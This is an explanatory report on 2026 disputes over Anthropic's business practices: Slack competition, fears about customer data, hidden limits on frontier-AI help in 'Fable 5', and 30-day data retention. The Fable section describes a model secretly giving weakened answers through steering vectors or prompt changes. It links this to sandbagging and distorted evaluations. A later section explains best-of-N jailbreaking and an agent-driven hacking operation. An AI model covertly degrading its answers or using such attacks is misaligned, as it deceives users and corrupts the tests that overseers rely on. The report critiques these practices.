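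Salesforce promoted the launch of Claude Tag on social media, which confused some of its own staff. The Information pointed out that Slackbot was a similar product and ran on Anthropic's technology. *Claude Tag Raises a Bigger Question* (Semjonova, 2026) reported that some employees thought the difference between the two was tiny. Andrej Karpathy, who works at Anthropic, made things worse with a since-deleted post saying Claude Tag was not "like some crappy Slack bot". Slack's leaders answered that Slackbot could see the whole workspace, while Claude Tag saw only the channels people added it to. *Salesforce AI Co-opetition Explained* reported that this did not impress many employees. It also quoted Gaurav Kheterpal, a member of a Salesforce advisory board, who called Claude Tag "what Slackbot was supposed to be".

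This case fits the builders' complaint least well of the three. Salesforce owns the platform where the two products compete, and it chose to allow Claude Tag there, as it had already done with agents from OpenAI, Perplexity and Atlassian. Its shares rose by about 8% in the days around the launch, so investors don't seem to have seen Claude Tag as a threat.

On 26 August, Salesforce and Anthropic announced a wider partnership called Claudeforce. Salesforce (2026) said that Claude would be the default model across Slack, powering Slackbot for individual users while Claude Tag served teams. Salesforce would also give Claude Code to all its developers, and Anthropic would keep using Salesforce and Slack internally. Slackbot survived with a clearer role, but Salesforce ended up more dependent on Anthropic. A press release can't show how many Slack users now choose Claude Tag over Slackbot.

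### What The Information reported on 11 June

The Information's June investigation, which also reported Figma's complaint, examined how Anthropic treats its business customers. The Information counted 13 industry-specific tools, from Claude Code in February 2025 to the legal, finance and small-business products of May 2026, or nearly one a month. Most of these were launched publicly, so the count is easy to check.

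The report also found that Anthropic no longer always told customers, as it once had, when it was about to launch something that might compete with them. The claim, which PYMNTS relays, rests on what people told The Information, and Anthropic did not immediately answer PYMNTS's request for comment. The finding is plausible, since a company launching a tool every month has more customers to warn and more secrets to protect. Advance notice matters because it gives customers time to change their plans or line up another model.

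The most serious allegation came from one coding startup, which said Anthropic told it to raise its spending by 50% if it wanted to stay in the promotions around new model launches. No other company has publicly described the same demand, so this is one customer's version of a negotiation. Suppliers often reserve joint publicity for their biggest buyers, but Anthropic also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. A rival that has to spend more with Anthropic to stay in those promotions is therefore helping to fund Claude Code's growth.

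Quinn Slack, chief executive of the coding startup Amp and a longtime Anthropic customer, told The Information that a single winner in the model race could "push around and stomp" its customers. His warning applies only if one company wins, and in the spring none had. Brookings noted that a builder cut off by Anthropic could switch to OpenAI's or Google's models, which were about as good at coding, or to cheap Chinese open-weight models.

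Builders had nonetheless lost some of their bargaining power. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reported that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%, and the five largest together supplied about 25%. Amplifying repeats a claim that Cursor once brought in 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue, which can't have been true for 2025 as a whole. Either way, losing its largest builder would have hurt Anthropic less in 2026 than a year earlier.

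### Whether Anthropic used its customers' data

Many executives suspect that Anthropic learns their business from what they send it and then copies it. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, said on CNBC that customers of the AI laboratories were "livid" and believed the laboratories would get their intellectual property. According to Semafor, AI laboratories also learn how a bank or a law firm works through the engineers they send to help large customers install their models. Will Wilson, chief executive of the software-testing company Antithesis, called it "very uncomfortable" to send everything to a company that might be trying to replace you, though he also said he was not scared of Anthropic.

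There is no public evidence that Anthropic used a customer's data to build a competing product. No former employee has described it, no document has surfaced, and neither Semafor nor the published accounts of The Information's investigation give an example. Anthropic states in its terms for business customers that it will not do this. The accusation is still only a suspicion, but the lack of evidence doesn't settle the question because outsiders would struggle to detect a breach.

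Anthropic's products are also easy to explain without assuming that it used customers' data. Its many programmers could learn what a coding tool needed by using one. At the launch of Claude Tag, the company said an internal version was already producing 65% of its product team's code. Anyone could see from Harvey's success that lawyers would pay for help with documents. Anthropic could also use its sales figures by industry to decide which market to enter next, and a promise about customers' data doesn't prevent that.

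At an investors' event that summer, an audience member asked Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, why companies should trust Anthropic not to steal their business. Mohiuddin called it "a fair question", because Anthropic both builds models and sells applications. He said Anthropic was trying to "elevate the floor of what's possible" for everyone, not to replace the companies in a market or pick its winners. "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor," he added, referring to two of its rivals in coding.

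Cursor's revenue supports his last point. But the builders mostly object to the terms of competition, and a company can survive while paying its rival for every request. In his answer, Mohiuddin made no commitment to them on notice, prices or early access to new models.

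## Researchers' complaint about Fable 5's limits on AI development

Application builders feared that Anthropic might weaken Claude for customers it competed with. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was already doing this to people who develop frontier models, through hidden limits in Fable 5. It soon made the limits visible but did not remove them.

### What the system card disclosed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a 319-page report on the models' tests, risks and safeguards. The disputed passage was on page 13, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, drew attention to it on the day of the release in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Willison (2026), under the same title, quoted more of the original passage, which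 Anthropic rewrote two days later.

The limits applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development". LLMs are large language models, such as Claude. Anthropic gave three examples: building pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares huge amounts of text and feeds it to a new model in the first stage of training; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads that training over many chips; and the design of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations.

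Fable 5's safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology worked openly, as did one against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. When one of these detected a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. For AI development there was no fallback and no notice. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse, and it named three methods for doing so:

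- **Prompt modification** changes the user's request, or adds instructions to it, before the model reads it.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations while it works, to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** is a cheap form of extra training that adjusts only a small number of parameters, which gives a variant of the model that behaves differently.

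Anthropic presented these as examples and did not say which it had used. It reported that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with signs of apparent distress, and that the version it launched did not increase those signs. So at least some of the prototypes interfered with the model's reasoning, which is a bigger intervention than leaving details out of an answer.

Some coverage confused these limits with the safeguard against distillation. WinBuzzer, for example, described the hidden limits as a measure against copying the model. The safeguard against distillation was separate, and users could see it from the start.

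### How much work the limits affected

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". It left out both figures when it rewrote the passage.

Even 0.03% of all requests could be a large share of the requests from the organisations affected. Suppose 1,000 organisations each send 1,000 requests, a million in all. Then 0.03% is 300 requests, and if they all come from one organisation, Anthropic is weakening 30% of the answers that organisation gets.

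The true share could be well above or below 30%. AI developers are probably heavy users of Claude, and if the organisation in the example sent ten times as many requests as the average, its share would fall to about 3%. Anthropic wrote "fewer than 0.1%", so the same 300 requests would fall on fewer customers, which would raise the share. It also wrote "concentrated", so some of the affected requests may have come from organisations outside this group.

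Even 3% could matter to a team that uses Claude as a coding agent, because an agent sends many requests during one task. If each request independently had a 3% chance of a weakened answer, a task of 50 requests would have a 78% chance of including at least one. In practice the affected requests would cluster in certain tasks, so they would seriously harm a few projects and leave most of the team's work untouched.

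Ready took the 0.03% to be a share of developers, but it is a share of traffic. The share of organisations could be about three times as large. Either way, Anthropic was right that very few customers would meet the limits, but the dispute was about how it treated those customers.

### Weakened answers without notice

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made the fullest case against the secrecy in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the hacking and biology filters oversensitive, but thought Anthropic was entitled to use them and had consistently told users about them. He objected that the company was "misleading their users" about its limits on AI development. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI", meaning AI that doesn't do what the people relying on it want.

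Anthropic could fairly answer that it had published the policy, which is how Lambert knew about it. But a customer who had read page 13 knew only that some answers would be worse, not which ones. Ready said that if Claude gave him bad advice on an AI component, he couldn't know whether the model was confused, his problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Language models make mistakes often enough that a deliberately poor answer would look like an ordinary mistake. An engineer could lose days following it, and would presumably have paid Fable's full price for it.

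Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the practice "shockingly hostile" and said it could silently damage all sorts of work, including some of his own. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The dispute therefore extended beyond Anthropic's usual one with supporters of open models.

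The system card contains a good argument for Lambert's view. In it, Anthropic lists undermining research and development inside other AI developers as one way a misaligned Claude could contribute to a catastrophe. The hidden limits had Claude do a mild version of this on Anthropic's orders. An important difference is that a company chose and disclosed the limits, whereas a misaligned model would act on its own. But an engineer at another laboratory would have seen much the same thing in both cases. Anthropic seems to have noticed the connection, because its original discussion of that risk had a footnote about the alignment of models with these safeguards. It deleted the footnote after it changed the policy.

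### Outside tests of the model

Understanding AI reported that critics also worried the limits would stop academics from measuring what Fable 5 could do. Researchers test a model by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. A test task that asks for part of a training system looks the same as a real request for one, so the hidden limits could apply to both.

Suppose a researcher gives the model 100 tasks in AI development, of which it would complete 60 without restrictions. If hidden limits apply to 30 of the tasks and halve its success rate on them, it completes 51. The researcher publishes 51 as the model's ability and has no way to discover the error. With a visible fallback, the researcher can see which 30 tasks the other model answered and report the remaining 70 separately.

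This mistake would be especially unfortunate in AI development, because researchers who worry that AI will speed up its own progress need to know how good the models are at this work. Hidden limits would make Fable 5 look less capable, and so less worrying, than it was. Safety researchers already check models for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for it and reported the results in the same system card.

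Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks that it ran five times each, illustrate how much safeguards can change a score. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, about 93 of 445, a safeguard stopped it and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own, so the safeguards removed about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over it. Readers can understand Fable 5's lower score because Anthropic counted the fallbacks. An outside tester could not have counted them if the limits had been hidden.

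The problem was smaller for testers invited by Anthropic, which can give them versions of the model that the public doesn't get. One of them, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, examined the model's skill at AI research and reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's. Academics who buy access like any other customer have to test the model with its safeguards on. The hidden limits lasted only days, so they probably distorted few published results, but they gave testers a reason to wonder about later results.

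### A company limiting its competitors' work

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic had the top model and was using it for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's lead would grow. His alternative, quoted in Fortune (2026), was for the laboratory with the best model to agree not to use it for frontier work, while everyone else could. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote.

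That conclusion is too strong. A rival with large resources could use Fable 5 to catch up with Anthropic and then overtake it, which would advance the frontier. Howard's rule would work only if each new leader also stopped. His objection to the unequal treatment was stronger, because the limits slowed other developers but not Anthropic. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 in their own research before its release, and the system card includes an example of the model investigating a new way of steering models.

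Will Brown, research lead at the AI company Prime Intellect, said Anthropic seemed to be starting to "pull the ladder up behind them". Ball thought the policy might interest antitrust enforcers, and wrote that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Strengthening that argument was probably the most damaging effect of the episode, because Anthropic asks people to believe its warnings about danger are sincere even when they suit its business.

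Ready addressed the same issue from the perspective of a small customer. For his travel app, he himself trained an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings, and a reranker, which puts search results in a better order. He wrote that models like the ones he now adapts for the app had been frontier research five years earlier. If ordinary companies keep adopting techniques from the laboratories, more of them will do work that resembles frontier development.

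Anthropic's examples do not resemble a travel app, and its estimate of 0.03% suggests that it did not mean to catch people like Ready. His point about the moving boundary is still good, because Anthropic alone sets it. Anthropic now acknowledges in its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, that "benign machine learning work" can trigger the safeguard. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about the effect on cancer and Alzheimer's research. Such a project might need help with both biology and AI, two of the subjects on which Fable 5 limited its help.

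### Anthropic's reasons for the limits

Anthropic's main concern was that Claude would help other developers build AI systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It had described this risk in a February report, and it admitted that it was uncertain how severe the risk was. It pointed out that its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a technical measure that would also work against the companies most willing to break that rule. Understanding AI took those companies to be rivals, especially in China.

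There is a serious argument for the limits. A company that sells everyone a model good enough to speed up AI research shares part of its lead with every other developer, including the careless ones. If it believes advanced AI could be catastrophic, it has a reason not to sell that capability, even if it keeps using the model itself. Howard's objection is weaker against this argument than against a general wish to slow AI down, because this argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. People who doubt that Anthropic is more careful will think it is only protecting its position.

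By Anthropic's own account, the danger in June was still mostly in the future. The company judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers in AI research and saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Willison thought the justification "still feels pretty science-fiction". A model can greatly help a rival's engineers long before it can replace them, so Anthropic's assessment is compatible with its limits on Fable 5, though it does mean the company was acting on a forecast.

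Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had fully legitimate reasons for not wanting others to develop frontier models with Fable, even if some were competitive. But he considered it a serious mistake to keep the limits hidden.

Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden the safeguard until it dropped the secrecy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the explanation from the company's account for developers. Users can probe a visible safeguard and learn from each notice something about what it detects, so Anthropic has to make it robust, which takes time. It could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and so release Fable 5 sooner, with very few false alarms. Anthropic had treated false alarms as the main harm to users and had given too little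 weight to their trust in the answers.

### The apology and the visible fallback

Anthropic released Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and criticism began within hours. Late on Wednesday 10 June, the company said it would make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. On Thursday, Anthropic gave developers the details and published a revised system card with a list of the changes.

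| | Limits announced on 9 June | Limits after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answers a flagged request | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps; none on the API unless the developer has set up a fallback |
| What the customer sees | An ordinary answer | A notice in the apps, or a reason for the refusal on the API |
| False alarms | Very few, by Anthropic's account | More, at least at first |
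| Work restricted | Frontier model development | Frontier model development |

The new version is close to what Lambert had asked for. In his essay, he wondered why Anthropic didn't have a classifier that moved AI research requests to a weaker model, as it did for hacking and biology.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. It wrote in the revised card that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch Fable 5 quickly, and would work on precision afterwards. The biology safeguard was so broad that Fable 5 fell back when Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" that Wednesday, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

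The tradeoff was still worth it for most researchers. A researcher who sees a false alarm loses a few minutes and can ask another model, but may build on an answer that was secretly weakened. Lambert's complaint about being misled no longer applied, and testers could now tell which model had answered.

The other objections remained. Testers could see that Fable 5 had not answered a question about distributed training, but without special access they still couldn't measure how well it would have answered. Howard's complaint about unequal treatment also stood, because Anthropic could still use the model for work it refused to do for others. Willison welcomed the change and said it would be "a whole lot better" if Anthropic dropped this category of refusals entirely.

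### What still applies after Fable 5.2

Anthropic has kept its promise about visibility. Fable 5 returned after the export controls in June with a new safeguard against hacking, and Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that users would be notified of blocked requests. Its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, describes a notice in the conversation and a label showing which model answered.

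The same page says a "narrow set" of tasks remains restricted, such as distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, and writing kernels for certain non-standard chips. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's calculations directly on a chip. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one with a document someone else wrote.

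By September, false alarms seem to have become less of a problem for the AI development classifier. Anthropic listed this category among those with its lowest false-positive rates, though it gave no figure, and cited the low rates as a reason to charge for refusals. If the classifier blocks a request before Claude has written anything, the customer still pays for the text sent. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. A blocked 4,000-token request to Fable 5 costs four cents, plus the price of any answer from another model. The charge is small, but researchers also pay it when the classifier blocks a harmless request by mistake.

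Anthropic has eased Fable 5's limits more for biologists than for AI researchers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%. Organisations that do legitimate work in biology or computer security can also apply to have some restrictions lifted. Anthropic mentions no such programme for AI researchers in its pages on Fable or Opus. The difference makes sense if Anthropic is worried about rival developers, since vetting can show that a laboratory is respectable but not that it will never compete. That explanation leaves out academics who study how to train models and have no product to sell.

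The restriction now extends beyond the Fable models. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers for frontier model development and falls back to Opus 5, which has none. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work, so many more people now use a model with these limits than when only Fable had them. Anthropic says the limits shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

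Anthropic's explanation has changed in emphasis too. The June system card began with the danger of helping developers who had weaker safeguards, though it also mentioned Anthropic's commercial terms. *Refusals and fallback* describes the category as requests that could help develop "competing AI models", which those terms restrict, and gives no safety reason. A technical guide is not the place for a full justification, but a developer who looks up why Claude refused a request will find the commercial reason, which critics had suspected all along.

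It is less clear whether the limits apply to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists only the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. It also promotes the model for machine-learning research, including experiments that remove parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. In late November, the developer guide still listed Fable 5 and 5.1, but not 5.2, among the models with classifiers.

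The limits probably still apply to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also named only biology and cybersecurity when introducing that model's additional safeguards, yet Fable 5.1 restricts frontier development, according to the help page. The product page for 5.2 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has dropped the restriction. Anthropic had also added the limits to the less capable Opus 5.5 only weeks earlier, so removing them from its strongest public model would be odd. Anthropic can promote Fable 5.2 for machine learning and still keep the limits, because most machine-learning research involves no work on large training systems or chip design.

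## Business customers' complaint about 30-day data retention

Companies that used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep everything they sent to the model, and all its answers, for 30 days. This condition took effect on the same day as Fable 5's limits on AI development, which few customers ever encountered. The retention rule mattered to many more companies, especially in banking, medicine and law.

Some of these companies had been using Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers after processing them. Anthropic approves this organisation by organisation. Even then, it keeps the results of its safety checks and any data it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. If its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the requests and answers for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

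### What the policy allows

Anthropic calls the models under the new rule Covered Models. By December 2026, these were versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days, after which the company automatically deletes the text unless it is subject to a safety investigation or must be kept by law. The rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, or for businesses without a zero-retention arrangement. Businesses with one could keep it for all other Claude models.

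Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read a stored conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after automated systems flag it for potential harm. A tamper-proof log records each access, and reviewers cannot suppress the entries.

*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, by the research firm Forrester, warned that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. These companies did have to accept data storage to use Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, but Anthropic did not start storing their data without asking. The API rejects a request to Fable 5 from an organisation with zero data retention until an administrator turns on storage and accepts the terms. The administrator can do this for one workspace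 without changing the others. Companies that refused kept the protection they already had.

The rule also applies to companies that buy Claude through a cloud platform. Anthropic says that text stored through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform stays in Amazon's or Google's systems. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic processes the data itself, and a company with zero data retention has to create a separate Azure subscription to use the models.

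Amazon's documentation is less reassuring. To use Fable 5, a Bedrock customer has to choose a setting called "provider_data_share". According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer who chooses it instructs Amazon to retain data and share it with model providers as they require. The setting may permit more sharing than normally takes place, but a bank's lawyers would still have to go by what the bank had agreed to rather than the summary on Anthropic's help page.

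### How storage helps to catch misuse

A safety check that examines each request separately and keeps no record of it can miss an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 500 would have a 92% chance of at least one success. The attack would be obvious to anyone who saw the 500 requests together.

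Other misuse is harder to spot because no single request looks wrong. A thief might use one account to ask for a list of a company's servers, a second to ask for a script that tests passwords, and a third to ask for a program that copies large files. System administrators ask for such things every day. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a real operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent in that operation passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

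Anthropic wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen credentials belonging to business customers. This was its answer to the objection that it has little reason to watch hospitals and banks, since they don't hack anyone. An attacker who has a bank's login details looks like the bank until someone compares the new traffic with the old.

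This argument supports looking across requests more strongly than it supports keeping all the text. Anthropic already kept the results of its safety checks for customers with zero data retention, so it could have noticed an account that set off hundreds of alarms. The full text is most useful when nothing set off an alarm, or when investigators learn only later what to look for. Anthropic's policy pages don't include the number of attacks found through stored conversations, or the reason for choosing 30 days rather than seven or 90.

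By 2 April, more than two months before it released Fable 5, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, so the company is unlikely to have thought of the safety reason for the rule afterwards to answer its critics. It also had time to work out an alternative with its customers before the launch, but by its own account did so only after many of them had found the rule difficult to accept.

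### One contract under both arrangements

Suppose a lawyer working on a secret merger asks Claude to find unusual clauses in the draft contract. On 1 July, the law firm's software sends the model the whole contract along with the question.

| | Zero data retention, with another Claude model | 30-day retention, with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| While Claude answers | The model reads the contract and classifiers check the request | The same |
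| After the answer | Anthropic stores neither the contract nor the answer | Anthropic, or the cloud company, stores both |
| During July | There is no stored text to search or open | Automated systems compare the request with others |
| On 31 July | There is nothing to delete | Automatic deletion |
| If the systems flag the request | Anthropic may keep it for up to two years | Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, and approved reviewers can open it |

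The lawyer normally has to send the contract again with each follow-up question, because the API does not carry the conversation over from one request to the next. If the lawyer asks one on 10 July, a second copy stays in storage until 9 August.

Zero data retention covers a PDF sent inside the request, but not one that the software first uploads to Anthropic's separate file storage. Anthropic keeps an uploaded file until somebody deletes it or it reaches an expiry date that the customer has set. A law firm with zero data retention could therefore leave a contract on Anthropic's servers for months by uploading it this way.

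Anthropic can keep flagged text with or without 30-day retention, but it will probably flag more with 30-day retention. Systems that compare a month of requests will find patterns that checking each request separately would miss, and some of those will be false alarms. For example, a law firm that defends people accused of fraud might well send a series of documents about how to hide money.

### What storage costs a bank, hospital or law firm

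The simplest risk is that a breach would expose the stored data. At any moment, the storage holds the last 30 days of a customer's traffic, so a bank that sends 10,000 documents a day would have about 300,000 of them there. The security firm Security Arsenal pointed out that an intruder can't take old requests that the provider never kept. Coding agents increase the risk because they read so much. In lebovic's Hacker News thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a commenter observed that an agent's traffic is "basically your entire codebase".

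Stored conversations can also be sought as evidence in a lawsuit. In legal discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and sometimes from outsiders. An opponent could try to obtain a copy held by Anthropic or Amazon, and a court order could stop its deletion. The copy would include the lawyer's questions, and an opponent might learn more about the client's worries from them than from the contract. Legal privilege should protect much of this material, though the law firm might have to prove that in court.

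The retention rule also affects customers' duties to clients and regulators. According to Anthropic, companies that add another vendor to hold their data have to notify all their customers and update their contracts. They also have internal rules on how to store and audit such data. Many work under strict rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug safety reports. If an Anthropic reviewer opened a flagged conversation, the customer could be in trouble with clients or regulators even if the reviewer acted properly.

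The 30-day retention is somewhat less of a problem for hospitals than it seems, because HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows an outside company to store patients' data under the right agreement. Anthropic offers an arrangement for this, with encryption, access controls and audit logs, and tells organisations that use it that they do not also need zero data retention. A hospital still has to check whether its agreement covers Fable, and it still risks a breach.

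### Staff access, training and competing products

Customers also had fears about what Anthropic would do with the data, including that its employees would read it. According to 凤凰网科技, a spokesperson told the Journal that employees could not, but the written policy rules out access only "by default". The policy gives a flag only as an example of a reason for review, so there may be other grounds for access. 凤凰网科技 may also have left out a qualification that the spokesperson made. Anthropic was not hiding the exception, since its help page already included the passage about reviewers in July.

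Some customers can partly check this commitment. Eligible organisations can encrypt their data with a key they control, and every operation Anthropic performs with the key appears in the customer's own cloud audit log. Automated systems also use the key, so an entry doesn't prove that a person read anything. Eligible organisations can also add audit logs of access to their data. Those should be more informative, though the customer has to trust Anthropic to record every access.

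Anthropic's written policy on training is as firm as its spokesperson's promise. The company commits never to train models on retained data without the customer's express permission. In its June launch text, quoted in the Hacker News thread, it also promised not to use the data "for any non-safety-related purpose". That wording still seems to let Anthropic train its safety classifiers on customers' conversations. Customers can't verify that Anthropic complies, because they can't inspect its training data. They could sue over a breach, but they would probably need a leak or a whistleblower to learn of one.

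The third fear was that Anthropic would study the data to plan competing products. The spokesperson's two reported promises don't quite rule this out, since a product manager could learn a lot from a customer's conversations without training a model on them. The June text does rule it out, because planning a product is not a safety purpose. Customers can't verify this directly, but if only approved safety reviewers can open a conversation, and a log records each visit, it would be hard for a product team to browse conversations unnoticed.

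### Which companies objected

*Zero, with an asterisk*, an online essay about the policy, reported that Microsoft told its employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work, even though Microsoft resells the model. This is the most striking refusal but one of the least well documented, since the essay is a weak source for such a large claim. Cursor offered Fable 5 to its customers but required administrators to accept the retention terms first, according to a user's post on its forum, *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models*.

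The best evidence that the complaint was widespread comes from Anthropic. In September it acknowledged that many business customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models that required retention. It said it had worked on a solution with more than 100 customers, and had talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank classed as systemically important worldwide. Anthropic had some reason to stress how widely it had consulted, but little reason to invent resistance to its own policy. The figures don't show how many of these companies had refused to use Fable 5 and how many used it while asking for better terms.

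Wells Fargo was one of the banks involved. Its chief information security officer, Munish Kumar Sharma, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, "We helped shape these safeguards because our industry needs them." According to Anthropic, the customers generally accepted that storage had safety value and objected mainly to who held the data and who could see it.

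### How the terms had changed by December 2026

Reuters reported on 20 August that Anthropic planned to let business customers hold the stored data themselves. At about the same time, OpenAI promised approved businesses zero data retention on its most capable models. Anthropic announced its system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and opened a public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep requests and answers on their own servers.

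Under the new system, requests and answers go into cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of misuse. If they find any, they create a Safety Case, a report that excludes the requests and answers, and the customer's security team investigates. Pogorelec reported that no one at Anthropic or the cloud company can review the conversations, and that they aren't used to train models or classifiers. That closes the gap in the June wording. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data.

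Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the result as complete privacy, the same as under a zero data retention policy. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, had already disputed this in August, arguing that it matters whether a copy exists as well as where it is. The two arrangements are nearly equivalent if Anthropic is breached, because in both cases it has no stored conversations to lose. They differ in legal discovery, because the law firm in the example would now hold a record of its lawyers' questions, which an opponent could demand from the firm directly. Most large companies will probably accept that, since they already store their own emails and contracts.

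Eligible customers could also use Fable with ordinary zero data retention until the new system was ready for them, though only for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this option at any time. The concession is hard to reconcile with the company's argument about stolen credentials, since thieves can steal them from a large bank too. Presumably, Anthropic was either willing to accept that risk for a few months from customers it had vetted, or found the commercial cost of refusing them too high.

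CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstated the change. In December, 30-day storage was still the default for every Covered Model, including Fable 5.2. The new system did not yet support Microsoft Foundry, batch requests or the agents that Anthropic hosts. Companies had to qualify for an exception, so a large bank that had helped design the system was much better placed to get one than a small law firm with equally confidential files.

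## The case that Anthropic's warnings about open-weight models serve its own business

A company that didn't want Anthropic to store its requests could run an open-weight model on its own computers instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been warning that powerful open-weight models could be dangerous because nobody can withdraw them or update their safeguards after release. By July 2026, critics in the industry and in government were accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to protect itself from competitors.

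### The critics' argument

The critics seldom spell out the whole argument, but it has four steps:

1. Open-weight models are cheap substitutes for Claude.
2. Public fear of these models leads to rules.
3. The rules would burden the makers of open-weight models more than Anthropic.
4. Anthropic therefore gains from its own warnings, so they deserve suspicion.

Open models can replace Claude for some work. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can sell access to the model, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic's Invasion of Slack* reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was keeping its AI spending flat while its usage rose, by experimenting with open models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot. If open models win, AI will become more like a commodity. Axios'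 *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that this could squeeze profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Vishal Misra, the Columbia vice dean, told the Journal that public fear gave Anthropic "leverage to get regulations done in their favor." According to 凤凰网科技, he also thought the company's claims about safety and risk did not stand up to scrutiny. In *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, Bokhari (2026) acknowledged that Amodei was not asking for a ban on open models, but argued that mandatory safety testing and a crackdown on distillation could still greatly restrict their development and spread.

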